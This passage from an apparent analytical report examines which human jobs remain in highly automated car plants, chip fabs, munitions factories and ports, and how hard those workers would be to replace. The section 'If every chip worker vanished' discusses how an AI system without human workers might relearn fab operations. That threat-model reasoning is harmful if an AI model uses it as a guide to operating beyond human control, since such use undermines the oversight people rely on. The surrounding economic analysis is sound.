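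Autor and Neil Thompson have studied the same split across occupations. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains that automation can replace experts in one setting and complement their expertise in another. If automation removes the expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall. The weapons-parts maker Hadrian removed the expert part when it simplified its jobs.

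Xiaomi's plant probably has both component loaders and technicians. A newcomer could presumably learn to load components fairly quickly. Technicians would probably take longer to train, because Xiaomi developed all of the plant's manufacturing software and over 96% of its hardware itself, according to Chiang. No other company has people who already know those machines. Anyone checking the plant should ask how many people are in each group and how long they take to train.

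### How long the last few per cent will last

One view is that people will keep the last few per cent of the work for decades. Economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy of "weak links", in which the slowest-improving tasks limit total output however good machines get at the rest. Growth has historically depended on both automating more tasks and improving the machines. Fanuc's record fits this view, since the company opened its first fully automated line in 2001 and people there still help to assemble spindles.

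The opposing view is that general automation, in which systems can learn many different tasks, will quickly remove the remaining human work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data. When tasks depend on one another, more investment goes to those with the least data, which hold back the rest, and in the limit machines do everything. The model doesn't give a date for this, so it is compatible with a wait of decades.

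The last human steps in a factory could also disappear suddenly. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show that a firm may do best to give AI a whole run of consecutive steps, including some that people do better. They also find that AI is more likely to perform a step when it performs the neighbouring ones. If factories work the same way, several human steps could disappear together. Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that firms may need to automate tasks in bundles, even when the machines improve smoothly. A long, slow decline in staff is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the remaining human steps will disappear slowly.

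AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* describes another route, in which AI removes a costly bottleneck by designing the specialised machines that make products, without the need for humanoid robots. It treats jobs that need human-like adaptability, such as assembling one-off machines, as the least important to automate because they come up rarely. That is reasonable when estimating labour costs but a mistake when looking for chokepoints, because a plant can still stop if nobody is there to do a repair that takes one person an hour a month.

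The disagreement is about whether each leftover task needs its own engineering project. To find out, an observer could follow one plant through several product changes and count all human hours per unit, including repairs, reprogramming, remote work and contractors. On the slow view, those hours would level off, and each further cut would need a new purpose-built machine. On the fast view, unrelated tasks such as cleaning lenses, loading parts and fixing jams would disappear in quick succession after the plant installed a single general system, and the next product change would need no human programmers.

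Xiaomi's car plant could give an early hint of how fast robots will take over the factory work people still do. A fast takeover will look more likely if the robots' success rate at sorting covers and folding boxes rises from 90% to 98% much faster than it did at loading nuts, with little new engineering for each job. Fanuc's 25 years of automated production can't settle the question, because its robots mostly repeated fixed motions.

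## The people needed to make advanced chips

Chip fabs automated most of their routine work long ago, so they show which jobs people still do after extensive automation. Hardly anyone in a modern fab carries wafers. Much of the remaining work is looking after the machines, and chipmakers have only recently made a serious attempt to automate this work.

### A wafer's route through the fab

A fab builds a chip's circuits in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive material, print a pattern, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and clean off the residue. An advanced wafer goes through many hundreds of steps and spends roughly three months in the fab.

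Wafers travel between machines in closed boxes on hoists that run along the ceiling. Older fabs with low ceilings can use wheeled robots instead, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*. Software assigns each box to its next machine. It also does a growing share of process control, keeping conditions inside each machine within limits. Samsung, for example, has been developing small sensors that measure how evenly plasma, the charged gas that does the etching, spreads over a wafer. The system can already manage that evenness by itself, according to Shilov's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*.

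*삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이, 2026), a Korean trade newspaper's report on Samsung, says that people still maintain the equipment, supply it with parts and run the building's facilities. Engineers also install new machines and work on yield, the share of chips that come out working. When yield falls, they must find which of the hundreds of steps caused it. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, describes AI software that sorts defects into types and cuts this search from days to hours. A person still has to fix the machine that caused the defects.

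A fab can therefore be highly automated and still stop when something unusual happens. *Considerations for Realizing Autonomous Manufacturing by AX*, a SEMICON Korea talk by a consultant at a factory-software company, says that an autonomous plant, unlike a merely automated one, must also cope with exceptional situations. It puts most manufacturers at the second or third level of a five-level scale: inspection, monitoring, control, optimisation and autonomous operation. Fabs are probably further along than the average manufacturer.

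### One maintenance job, from alarm to restart

Plasma leaves a layer of polymer on the walls of an etching chamber, and the parts around the wafer erode. In December 2024, Lam Research, a US equipment maker, introduced a robot called Dextro to maintain these chambers and said that several advanced fabs were already using it.

1. Sensors detect that the chamber is drifting, or its maintenance falls due. Software can raise the alarm, but fabs generally lack a link that turns a predicted fault into a maintenance job, so a person usually plans the work.
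2. A technician fetches the new parts and unpacks them. Robots can rarely help, because the packaging and the delivery system assume human hands.
3. The fab takes the chamber out of production, and technicians make it safe and open it. Software can stop new wafers from arriving, but people normally do the rest.
4. Dextro can remove polymer from the chamber walls without anyone dismantling the lower chamber. Technicians who do this by hand need heavy breathing equipment, according to DIGITIMES.
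5. Dextro can also fit consumable parts and press them into place, twice as accurately as people do, according to Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset*. Seals are harder. Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, told an industry conference around 2024 that putting an O-ring into a machine was still a significant challenge for robots.
6. Dextro tightens the bolts that seal the vacuum. Engineers who did this by hand had a 5% error rate.
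7. Technicians pump the chamber back down to vacuum, check it for leaks and run test wafers. Instruments take the measurements, and an engineer decides whether the chamber can go back into production.

Lam Research's Dextro robot can clean, fit some of the parts and tighten the bolts, but people still do most of the work before and after. Price (2024) explains in *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* that a human operator controls the robot throughout, though the fab no longer has to send a team of technicians into the equipment. At launch, Dextro worked with only two series of Lam's etching machines, with more planned from 2025. In *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, SEMICON Korea's summary of a keynote on maintenance robots, Youbean Kim of Myongji University describes the industry's efforts so far as isolated pilot projects.

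Dextro reduces the number of people a job needs, but it may not make the remaining workers much easier to replace. It makes bolt-tightening more consistent, which probably helps a newcomer, but it doesn't help the engineer who has to work out why a freshly cleaned chamber is still making bad wafers.

Notebookcheck reports that Dextro maintains 50 to 100 chambers that need servicing every month, or two to three jobs a day. These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a fab could keep going without technicians. If a fab with 100 such chambers spread the work evenly over the month and then lost all its technicians, about 33 chambers would be overdue after ten days and all of them after 30. An overdue chamber wouldn't stop immediately, but it would be likely to spoil more wafers and break down more often. Since each wafer has to pass through many kinds of machine, output would probably start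 to fall within weeks. Training new technicians would take much longer unless the fab had greatly simplified the job.

### What the industry thinks is in the way

SEMI's Korean working group on autonomous fabs wrote a white paper to explain why preventive maintenance is still manual. It drew on a survey, in-depth interviews and a review of technical trends, according to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*. Only 79 company representatives, some of them from Intel, Samsung and SK hynix, answered the survey between 6 July and 31 August 2025, Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry* reports. SEMI had invited chipmakers, equipment suppliers and integrators from around the world, but its Korean office ran the survey (Shim, 2025, *Charting the Path to Autonomous Fab*). People who already cared about maintenance robots were probably more likely to reply.

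The white paper's best-known number, an average of more than eight years, is almost certainly a forecast. Asia Business Daily and Kim's keynote both give 8.23 years as the respondents' average estimate of how long it will take to automate preventive maintenance. Shim's *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, the association's own summary from April 2026, makes it sound like a measured delay by describing it as the gap between the industry's recognition of the need for standards and actual deployment.

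Counting from the survey, the average guess falls in late 2033. About half of the respondents said ten years, so the others must have averaged roughly six and a half, or early 2032. An average of 79 guesses is weak evidence about what will happen in the 2030s. It is more useful as a check on chipmakers that promise autonomous fabs by 2030, because some of the respondents work for those companies.

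Shim also reports that more than 97% of component logistics are not designed for robotic handling, but doesn't explain whether this counts parts, packages or deliveries. Whatever the exact share, if a person has to fetch a replacement ring, cut open its bag and hand it to a robot, the fab still needs a person there for every job, even if the robot installs the ring well.

Of the obstacles Kim reports, respondents most often named equipment that its makers had not designed for automation (87.3%, which would be 69 of the 79). Another problem is that each equipment maker has its own format for operating data and parts history, so software that predicts faults on one company's machines may not work on another's.

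SEMI proposes standards in eight areas. Three concern the machines, which should have robot-ready designs, modular construction and universal interfaces for robots. One covers the packaging and delivery of parts, and another covers cleanliness and safety. The remaining three, which deal with information, cover common data dictionaries and communication protocols, a link between fault prediction and maintenance, and digital twins. Digital twins are detailed software models of equipment or a whole fab, and would be used to check automated maintenance before anyone relies on it.

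SEMI blames the delay on missing standards, not on technology. That explanation is to be expected, since writing standards is a large part of SEMI's work. But equipment suppliers made the same complaint at a session that SEMI itself organised in Japan in late 2025, with speakers from Kioxia, Intel and Tokyo Electron. Yoshida's *Smart Manufacturing at SEMICON Japan 2025* reports that the suppliers described mismatched safety requirements, communication specifications and equipment interfaces.

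Warner instead pointed out that a human hand has 23 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, while most robot hands have fewer. He considered this one of the last big problems to solve. The two explanations are compatible, because better standards can make up for less dexterous robots. For example, if equipment makers redesigned a seal as a cartridge that a simple gripper could push into place, the robot would not need fingers as good as a technician's. This would mostly help with new machines. A fab with older equipment would have to replace it, modify it or wait for better robot hands.

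Some of this work has begun. In December 2025, SEMI set up a task force on how maintenance robots and equipment should exchange data. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which compete in memory chips, are working together on charging standards for mobile robots in fabs, according to Chen (2026) in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*. Shared charging standards don't replace workers, but companies probably wouldn't develop them unless they expected to use many robots, so such standards could be an early warning of further automation.

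### Samsung's 2030 target

Samsung aimed to have fabs free of human labour by 2030, according to Shilov, but its current timetable makes this look very unlikely. Its chip division has set up a robotics team that plans to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into fabs from 2028, according to 이. That would leave about two years to go from introducing these robots to removing all human labour. The team will probably start with preventive maintenance, according to *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026).

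Kim (2026), in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*, describes Samsung's company-wide goal as "AI-driven autonomous factories" by 2030, at home and abroad. Samsung could meet that goal and still employ people, since a factory's routine decisions can be automated while technicians do the repairs. A different part of the company is building the humanoid robot, which Samsung plans to show in January 2027 and use first in its own factories. The robot has an actuator at each finger joint so that it can rotate objects and adjust its grip, which is the ability Warner found lacking. Samsung's directors watched it for about 90 minutes in November 2026, but Kim gives no success rates, and a demonstration that short doesn't show whether the robot could work in a cleanroom for a year.

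In October 2026, Samsung began talks with the five largest equipment makers (Applied Materials, ASML, Lam, Tokyo Electron and KLA) about adding AI to their machines to catch faults early and reduce human intervention, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 반도체 협력사에 “AI로 장비 고장·오류 사전 대응” 주문...장비업계 기술 전략 바뀌나*.

Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, presents these plans as a response to a costly dispute over bonuses, and the headline of TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) also links them to strikes. This is the journalists' interpretation of Samsung's motives, and the company had adopted the 2030 target before the dispute. Still, a strike gives managers another reason to buy robots, in addition to those they already had. If the journalists are right, Samsung is an exception, because employers seldom automate to remove people who might refuse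 to work.

SK hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, also plans to have an autonomous fab by 2030, but gives a different reason. Doh Seung-yong, its head of digital transformation, said demand for AI chips is growing faster than manufacturers can expand, and new fabs take a long time to build (The Korea Times, 2026). The company therefore wants more output from the fabs it has. This supports Cotra's view that the main reward for automating fabs is more chips. *SK Hynix to build AI‑driven autonomous fab by 2030* (Hornbeck, 2026) reports that the company intends to extend automation deep into the cleanroom, but Doh did not say how many people would still work there.

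Less is public about TSMC's plans. SK hynix followed Samsung and TSMC in building a digital twin of its fabs (Buntz, 2026, *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin*). A twin helps engineers plan and test changes, but it isn't evidence that the fab will need fewer engineers. Leading manufacturers keep the details of their autonomy plans confidential, according to the SEMICON Korea talk on autonomous manufacturing, so outsiders will probably learn about a large cut in staff only after it has happened.

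### The people outside the fab

A fab with no employees would still depend on other companies' workers. Equipment makers send field engineers to install and upgrade machines and to fix faults that the fab's own technicians can't. The number a fab needs is hard to estimate because the headcounts that companies such as ASML publish also include designers, accountants and salespeople. A useful count would list the engineers qualified on each type of machine and how long each took to qualify.

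Maintenance robots could increase this dependence. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, has described them as a new service for customers who are short of skilled workers. A fab that replaced its own technicians with Lam's Dextro robots would rely on Lam's staff to repair and update them. Dextro works only on certain Lam machines, so the fab might need similar arrangements with other suppliers. An equipment maker's specialists also serve many customers, so a work stoppage by them could disrupt several competing chipmakers at once, whereas a strike at Samsung mainly hurts that company.

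A fab also depends on the workers who make its chemicals, gases and wafers. Switching suppliers may be slow even when another company sells the same material, because the fab has to check that the new supply doesn't harm yield. The quartz miners and linemen at Spruce Pine are several steps further up the supply chain, with stocks of crucibles and wafers between them and the fab.

After the fab, packaging plants cut up the wafers, connect the chips to one another and seal them. For AI processors, this includes stacking memory chips with heat and pressure. *HBM 쌓고 보이지 않는 먼지까지 잡는다…K반도체 장비 총출동* (권, 2026) reports that a machine that Semes, a Samsung subsidiary, showed in Seoul in October 2026 can bond up to 6,000 chips an hour to within a thousandth of a millimetre. No person could do this by hand, so packaging workers, much like fab workers, are needed to set up, supply and repair the machines.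 The buildings are also an obstacle to automation. DeukYong Yun of Amkor, a packaging company, told Semiconductor Engineering that mobile robots need suitable ceiling heights and dedicated elevators, which an old plant may not have.

### If every chip worker vanished

Cotra and Lee disagree about how much this experience would matter to an AI system that lost its human workers. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each have tacit knowledge of particular machines. An AI system with only the textbooks would be in the same position as the people left behind in Lee's example.

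Lee offers "decades" as a guess. The example is also extreme, because it removes everyone who could teach. If a fab lost one team of specialists, their colleagues, former employees and the equipment maker could help train a new one. The argument is therefore about extinction or a similar disaster, and is a poor guide to how long a strike would last.

The first of Cotra's two replies is that companies will already have trained AI systems on the workers' knowledge. SK hynix has started in this direction. In July 2025 it launched a trial version of an AI agent for equipment maintenance and planned to keep retraining its models on experience from the field, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Completes Development of In-house Generative AI 'GaiA'*. By March 2026 Doh was reporting that AI which draws on engineers' judgement had cut the time for tasks such as maintenance and defect analysis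 by more than half, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*. TrendForce says SK hynix reportedly judges the employees who qualify its equipment partly on whether they get AI software working there, which gives them a personal reason to pass on what they know.

However, the white paper says maintenance still relies heavily on operators' experience, and companies record many tasks by hand and in different ways. An AI system can't learn from work that was never recorded. The time saved at SK hynix also doesn't show how well the AI would do alone, because experienced engineers were there to notice its mistakes. A chipmaker could test this by having newcomers attempt a difficult repair with only the AI's instructions and comparing their results with those of veterans.

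The first reply is weaker for the rest of the supply chain. Collier pointed out that companies have less incentive to train AI on the many obscure components that fabs also need. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of those jobs without special training for each.

Her second reply is that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn what was lost. It would read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. How long this took would depend on how quickly it got the result of each trial. Test wafers can show within hours or days whether someone has reassembled an etching chamber properly. A fault that appears only in finished chips is much slower to correct, because a wafer takes about three months to get through the fab. Twenty rounds of correction, done one after another, would take about five years. The AI could try many variations at once and catch some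 faults early, which would shorten this considerably. But it would use up spare parts and chemicals while it learned, and their makers would have vanished too.

Digital twins could replace some of these experiments with simulations, but only where the model includes the behaviour being tested. A model is most likely to leave out the quirks of a particular machine, which are the core of Lee's argument. Lee accepts that an AI might by then have all the information it needed, so the disagreement is largely about how much knowledge companies will capture while the workers are still there.

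New fabs in the United States could help test this. Lee suspects that the difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge from Taiwan may be their main obstacle, though he says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. These fabs can still bring in living experts. If fabs outside Taiwan need years of help from visiting engineers to match Taiwanese yields, even with the best AI available, the task would probably be harder for an AI system with no engineers to consult. If they start to catch up with only a few visitors, Cotra's replies will be much more convincing.

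## The people needed to make weapons

Weapons factories vary widely in how much human work they need. In some of the newest US ammunition plants, as in semiconductor fabs, machines do the routine work and a small staff looks after them. A drone factory in Ohio began production in 2026 with no robots on the line.

### From steel bar to packed shell

Making the 155 mm shell, the US Army's standard artillery round, takes two main stages. At a metal-parts plant, workers and machines turn steel bars into empty shell bodies. In the second stage, called load, assemble and pack, workers and machines at another plant fill the bodies with explosive, fit other components and pack the finished rounds for shipment.

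Automation long ago removed most of the jobs at the Scranton Army Ammunition Plant in Pennsylvania, which makes metal parts. About 1,700 people worked there in three shifts in the 1960s. By the time of the U.S. Army's undated history *Scranton, PA*, fewer than 400 people did the work in two shifts. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported a staff of about 300 making more than 11,000 shell bodies a month. ABC News' *Pennsylvania ammo plant boosts production of key artillery shell* gave the same headcount in August 2024. Workers still inspected every round by hand at each step, though one new machine was doing the job of three.

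Scranton's capacity rose to about 16,000 bodies a month around that time, according to slides from the Army's Project Lead Joint Services (2025). If the plant ran at full capacity, each worker made about 53 bodies a month, up from 37 in 2023. Scranton also makes other sizes of shell, so output per worker assigned to 155 mm bodies would be higher.

### How many shells each worker makes

Planned output per worker is much higher in the last stage. General Dynamics, the contractor that runs Scranton, opened a load, assemble and pack plant near Camden, Arkansas, in April 2025. Expansion Solutions Magazine reports 185 new jobs and a planned output of 50,000 rounds a month from two production lines, or about 270 rounds a month per job. Ryan Oliver, an Army contracting officer who toured the plant, said machines drove everything, "with very few operators" (Urbaniak, 2025, *New production facility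 opens to streamline Army artillery production*).

Camden's figure of 270 rounds a month per worker excludes the people who make the shell bodies. At Scranton's rate, making 50,000 bodies a month would take about 940 people, about five times as many as at Camden. The two stages together would employ about 1,125 people and produce 44 rounds a month per worker, about a sixth of Camden's figure. Counting the workers who make the steel, explosives, propellant and fuzes would lower output per worker further.

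Camden is also well short of its planned output. In March 2026, almost a year after the plant opened, the Army's total production was only 36,000 rounds a month, according to *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (Breaking Defense, 2026). Even if all those rounds had passed through Camden, the plant would have handled 195 a month per job. Another last-stage plant, which opened in Parsons, Kansas, in April 2026, will add 12,000 rounds a month at full capacity, according to *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility* (Chambers, 2026).

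General Dynamics had never done the last stage of making this shell. The Army gave it the technical documents, reviewed its work and sent people to the site, and the plant opened two years after construction began. A company can therefore learn a job it has never done in a few years, at least with experts on hand. Camden is weaker evidence on whether an AI system could learn from the documents alone, the harder task that Cotra and Lee disagree about.

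### What has held production back

The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) examined the Army's effort to expand production. The Army had aimed to go from 14,000 rounds a month to 100,000 by October 2025. The inspector general concluded that metal parts were "the limiting factor" for reaching that goal, as Army Times (2026) reported. Breaking Defense gives the figures for each metal-parts plant:

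| Metal-parts plant | Planned bodies a month | Bodies a month in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

These plants made about 10,000 more shell bodies a month than the Army's total of finished rounds. The last stage of production may have been limiting output in March, even though metal parts were the larger obstacle to reaching 100,000 rounds a month. Alternatively, the official total may leave out Canada, since the two Pennsylvania plants alone made exactly that number, 36,000. Official counts have differed before. *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that the Army said in July 2025 it was making 40,000 rounds a month.

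The bottleneck has also moved. Major General John Reim, who then ran the Army's ammunition programmes, told Janes that metal parts had been the limit when the war in Ukraine began, but that his office had since shifted its focus to explosives and propellants. The problem at Mesquite then made metal parts the limit again.

The Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million and opened in May 2024 with what the Army called high levels of automation, but by March 2026 it had not made a single usable shell body. To save time, General Dynamics had adapted machines designed for an older type of shell. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) quotes Army officials who had recommended the company partly because of its 20 years of experience at Scranton, but that experience did not make the adapted machines work. The company now plans to invest its own money, reportedly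 $200 million, and replace the equipment.

The published version of the inspector general's report omits the faults, so readers can't tell whether more skilled technicians could have fixed them. But the failure shows why a planned headcount is poor evidence of how many people a plant needs. Nobody will know how many people Mesquite needs until it makes acceptable parts. Meanwhile, the Army has relied on its older plants.

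### Seventy people in Iowa

The most ambitious plan for cutting staff is the Future Artillery Complex, which the Army began building at its Iowa ammunition plant in July 2026. The complex will handle the last stage of production, from assembling components to final packaging. It will use automation heavily, especially around explosives, and monitor production digitally in real time, according to *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa* (Chambers, 2026).

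The builder's own announcement, MSM Group's *MSM North America wins U.S. Army contract*, gives a staff of about 70 and an output of 36,000 rounds a month. That would be about 514 rounds a month per job, nearly twice Camden's planned figure. If output reaches that level, about 70 people will handle the last stage of production for as many shells a month as the whole Army was making in March 2026.

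Production at the Future Artillery Complex in Iowa is due to start in September 2029. The schedule has already slipped once, as Wheaton (2023) expected completion in 2027 in *Safety key part of Joint Munitions Command's modernization effort*. Wheaton described the purpose as keeping workers away from explosives and sparing them heavy lifting. Jason Gaines, head of the company building the complex, says it will automate only "where it makes sense" (EDR Magazine, *CSG breaks ground on Future Artillery Complex in Iowa*). The 70 jobs cover manufacturing, quality assurance and operations support, but may not include outside contractors who repair the machines.

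Those 70 people could reduce US output only if other plants lacked the spare capacity to make up the loss. Altman reports that the Army expects to be able to load, assemble and pack 140,000 rounds a month by December 2027. If the metal-parts plants supplied about 100,000 bodies a month, Camden and Parsons could cover for Iowa during a walkout. The 70 would then not be a human chokepoint, but Scranton's workers would be, because the other metal-parts plants would have no spare capacity.

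But the published plans fall short of 140,000. Camden and Parsons account for 62,000, which leaves 78,000 for Iowa, more than twice what its present line can make. The new complex will open too late for 2027, and it will replace the present line rather than add to it. With 36,000 from Iowa, the total would be 98,000, with almost no spare capacity. A walkout by 70 people could then cut the country's output by more than a third once stocks ran out.

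### Will the Army always need skilled workers?

The Joint Munitions Command, which oversees 17 Army arsenals, depots and ammunition plants, says that even its fully automated line for 40 mm ammunition in Iowa relies on human oversight. Its commander, Brigadier General Dan Duncan, told Wheaton (*People and progress*, 2025) that the Army is "always going to need an artisan workforce".

One of Duncan's reasons is that some tasks require a feel that machines lack. This is plausible for today's machines, and it matches the trouble that robots have with seals in chip fabs, but it does not justify "always". A month after his interview appeared, the Army opened another 40 mm line, at a private plant in Wisconsin. Reim said there that manufacturing was moving from "a highly artisan process" to an automated one (Chambers, 2026, *The Army and AMTEC unveil new production line and testing range*). The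 line shows that a job can require artisans for years and then stop requiring most of them once somebody pays for the right machines, which in this case cost $21 million. It does not show that the Army can do without skilled people, because it makes practice ammunition and Reim did not say how many of them would remain.

Duncan also argues that because lives depend on the ammunition, someone who understands quality and reliability has to be in the plant. That is a good reason to want a responsible person there, but it doesn't show that production would stop without one. The command is already testing AI on one part of this work, checking X-rays of munitions for defects, while people still make the critical decisions. A fair test would give the AI and experienced inspectors the same X-rays, including some with known defects, and count the defects each missed. If the AI missed fewer, only the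 Army's rules would keep the inspectors in the plant.

The command's plans suggest another reason, which may be stronger than either of these. It wants production lines that can switch between types of munitions, and Duncan says it must "use the same space and workforce to do multiple things". Changing a line to a new product is among the last jobs factories automate, as at Xiaomi. An army that expects its needs to change quickly therefore has more use for versatile workers than one that makes the same shell for 50 years.

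### Why Anduril started without robots

Anduril, a US company known for autonomous weapons, builds its Fury combat drone largely by hand. Production began in March 2026 at Arsenal-1, a factory in Ohio, with about 30 workers whom the company had trained in California. John Malone, its head of production for autonomous airpower, described the line as "automation-free to start", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026).

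Anduril initially aims to build about 50 aircraft a year, and 150 with more shifts and workers. Output per worker can't be calculated from the current workforce of 30, because they are building only the first batches and Anduril has not said that they could build 50 in a year. The company plans to employ 250 people at Arsenal-1 by the end of 2026, but that figure can't be used either, because the factory will make other weapons too.

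Malone's caution comes from his time at Tesla. He says the carmaker tried to automate everything for its Model 3, which endangered its effort to expand production, and that workers ended up building cars in a tent in the car park. Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026) reports that he wants to learn from early production which jobs to automate. Candidates include painting, work on subassemblies and moving the aircraft between workstations. Until then, the company is avoiding large fixed equipment so that it can change the process. For example, a robot built to install wings would be hard to alter if the wings changed.

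Anduril has tried to make the aircraft easier to build. It chose aluminium over titanium, avoided parts that are hard to make, and says 94% of the components are commercially available. When workers had trouble applying an adhesive correctly, the company decided to stop using it. Even without robots, changes like these reduce the skill a job requires, and they might later make the job easier for a robot too.

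The lack of robots at Arsenal-1 is therefore weak evidence that Anduril will need human assemblers for long. Malone objects to machines that can do only one job in one place. His objection would largely not apply to a general-purpose robot, which could move to another workstation or learn a new way to attach a wing. If such robots become good enough, a factory with few fixed machines and a simple product might be one of the easier ones to automate.

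The current workers are probably hardest to replace now. At first, technicians follow each aircraft through all 22 workstations, so they learn to build the whole aircraft. As production grows, each will work at only one or two stations and eventually at one, which Malone says will leave a technician with only two and a half days' worth of work to learn. Anduril could then have many times more assemblers but replace each one much faster. It already has some protection against losing the first 30, because it could send people from its other sites, where it has built Furys.

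### Hadrian's plan for submarine parts

In March 2026 Hadrian, the weapons-parts maker that simplified its jobs, opened a factory in Cherokee, Alabama, to make parts for the Navy's Virginia- and Columbia-class submarines. Its chief executive, Chris Power, wants the plant to be about 80% automated and simple enough that Hadrian can train a new workforce in 30 days or less, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Hadrian launch partnership, open facility to build submarine parts*. The company estimates the plant will support up to 1,000 jobs.

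All of these figures are aims. Hadrian expected to start producing parts by the end of 2026 and to be fully operational within two years of opening. Power's 80%, like Xiaomi's 81%, came with no explanation of what it measures. John Phelan, then Navy Secretary, said at the opening that workers would be productive "in 30 days, not years", but the Navy has committed $900 million to the project and had a strong interest in praising it.

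If the plan works, automation will make Hadrian's factory workers easier to replace without reducing their number. Machines will do the technically difficult steps and people will do the simpler ones, so Hadrian could replace most workers within weeks. One machinist quitting would have little effect, but a walkout by all 1,000 could still be serious because Hadrian would probably need much longer than 30 days to train that many replacements.

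The engineers who design, program and repair the automation would probably take much longer to replace than the people who run it. Phelan said that Hadrian's system does work that used to require dozens of suppliers. A dispute at one of those small suppliers would have affected only some of the supply. If Hadrian's factories all depend on the same software and engineers, a small team could stop production at several of them at once.

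Employers can also shorten training with less automation. Bollinger Shipyards in Mississippi compresses shipbuilding courses that might traditionally take several years into 14 weeks, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Surge U.S. Arms Production Has a Huge Problem*. Of the 143 people it enrolled, 130 graduated. The graduates may still need experienced shipbuilders to supervise them, and they are unlikely to match a veteran welder. Even so, the case suggests that some long apprenticeships teach much that a worker does not need on the first day.

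### Explosives and rocket motors

The shell plants all depend on a few factories that make explosives. Kevin Capozzoli, whose company is developing automated explosives production, says that the United States relies on a single European source for TNT. He has a commercial interest in describing the industry as fragile, but *America's Munitions Bottleneck Is Becoming A National Security Problem*, which interviews him, also cites government reviews that found limited domestic capacity and too few suppliers. The country is working to raise its yearly capacity for RDX, another military explosive, from about 8 million pounds to 15 million. During the Second World War, US plants made more than a million pounds of explosives a day, enough to match today's yearly RDX capacity in about a week.

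According to Capozzoli, the country has the raw materials but lacks the capacity to process them. Adding capacity is slow partly because any change to an approved manufacturing process needs 18 to 24 months of testing and certification. This delay probably protects workers from being replaced by machines more than by other workers, because a recruit can learn the existing process, while a machine that does the job differently might change it. Replacing workers with robots could take two years even if a suitable robot already existed. A government at war could shorten the approval, at some risk of accidents or unreliable ammunition.

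Slow approval also makes a small experienced staff more valuable. A plant that cannot easily change its process needs people who understand its old equipment, and there are few other plants to hire them from.

Makers of solid rocket motors, which power many missiles, also face orders that rise and fall. *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, a study by Rumbaugh and Karako that Raytheon and two other companies helped fund, lists these cycles and complex supply chains among the obstacles to higher production. The cycles are likely to affect workers as well as machines, because skilled people let go when orders fall may have retired or taken other jobs by the time orders return.

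Camden, the Arkansas town near the new shell plant, is also a centre for rocket motors and missile components. Its defence firms compete for workers with each other and with lithium, timber, steel and food companies, and they draw people from as far away as Alabama. A local technical college is using a $20 million federal grant to build a centre that should train hundreds more students a year. Until those students graduate, a Camden defence firm that loses a team may have to hire from a neighbour, which moves the shortage to another part of the weapons industry.

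### Short of people, or short of something else

NOTUS reports that defence executives ranked materials first and labour second among their difficulties in a survey by the consultancy PwC and an industry association. Still, 74% named a shortage of skilled workers as a major constraint. Most (85%) thought they could meet a 25% rise in demand within 18 months, but only 47% thought they could double output in that time. A third saw no way to triple it.

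One way to tell whether a plant is limited by people or by equipment and materials is to ask what would happen if only its number of trained workers doubled. At Mesquite, shell production would have stayed at zero because the machines could not make acceptable parts. An explosives plant already running its equipment at full capacity would gain little. Around Camden, where employers are hiring from wherever they can, more workers would probably raise output until materials ran short.

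These answers are about growth, so they can mislead anyone who wants to know who could stop production. The Scranton plant has expanded slowly mainly because of problems upgrading its equipment, but it would make nothing if its 300 workers stayed home.

Ordinary turnover gives some idea of how well employers can replace people. McKinsey found attrition of about 14.5% in the industry, and at that rate a plant with 300 workers would lose about 44 a year. A plant that keeps output steady despite such losses must be constantly finding and training replacements, but it still has about 250 experienced workers to teach them. Nearly a quarter of the industry's manufacturing and engineering employees are 55 or older, so many of those experienced workers will soon retire.

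## The people needed to move goods and military supplies

A packed shell changes vehicles several times on its way to a gun, much as a container of parts does between a ship and a factory. Machines now do much of the driving and lifting on both routes, but people still handle many of the transfers between vehicles and often have to go out when a machine gets stuck.

### One container, from ship to factory

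At a port on the US East Coast, dockworkers release the bars and locks that hold a container on deck. A crane operator then lifts it ashore, another crane stacks it in the yard, and a clerk checks the truck that takes it away. The contract that followed the 2024 port strike keeps people in these jobs. At the automated terminal in Long Beach, the remaining jobs are probably mostly supervision and repair. The number of people working at an East Coast terminal is therefore a poor measure of how many a terminal needs.

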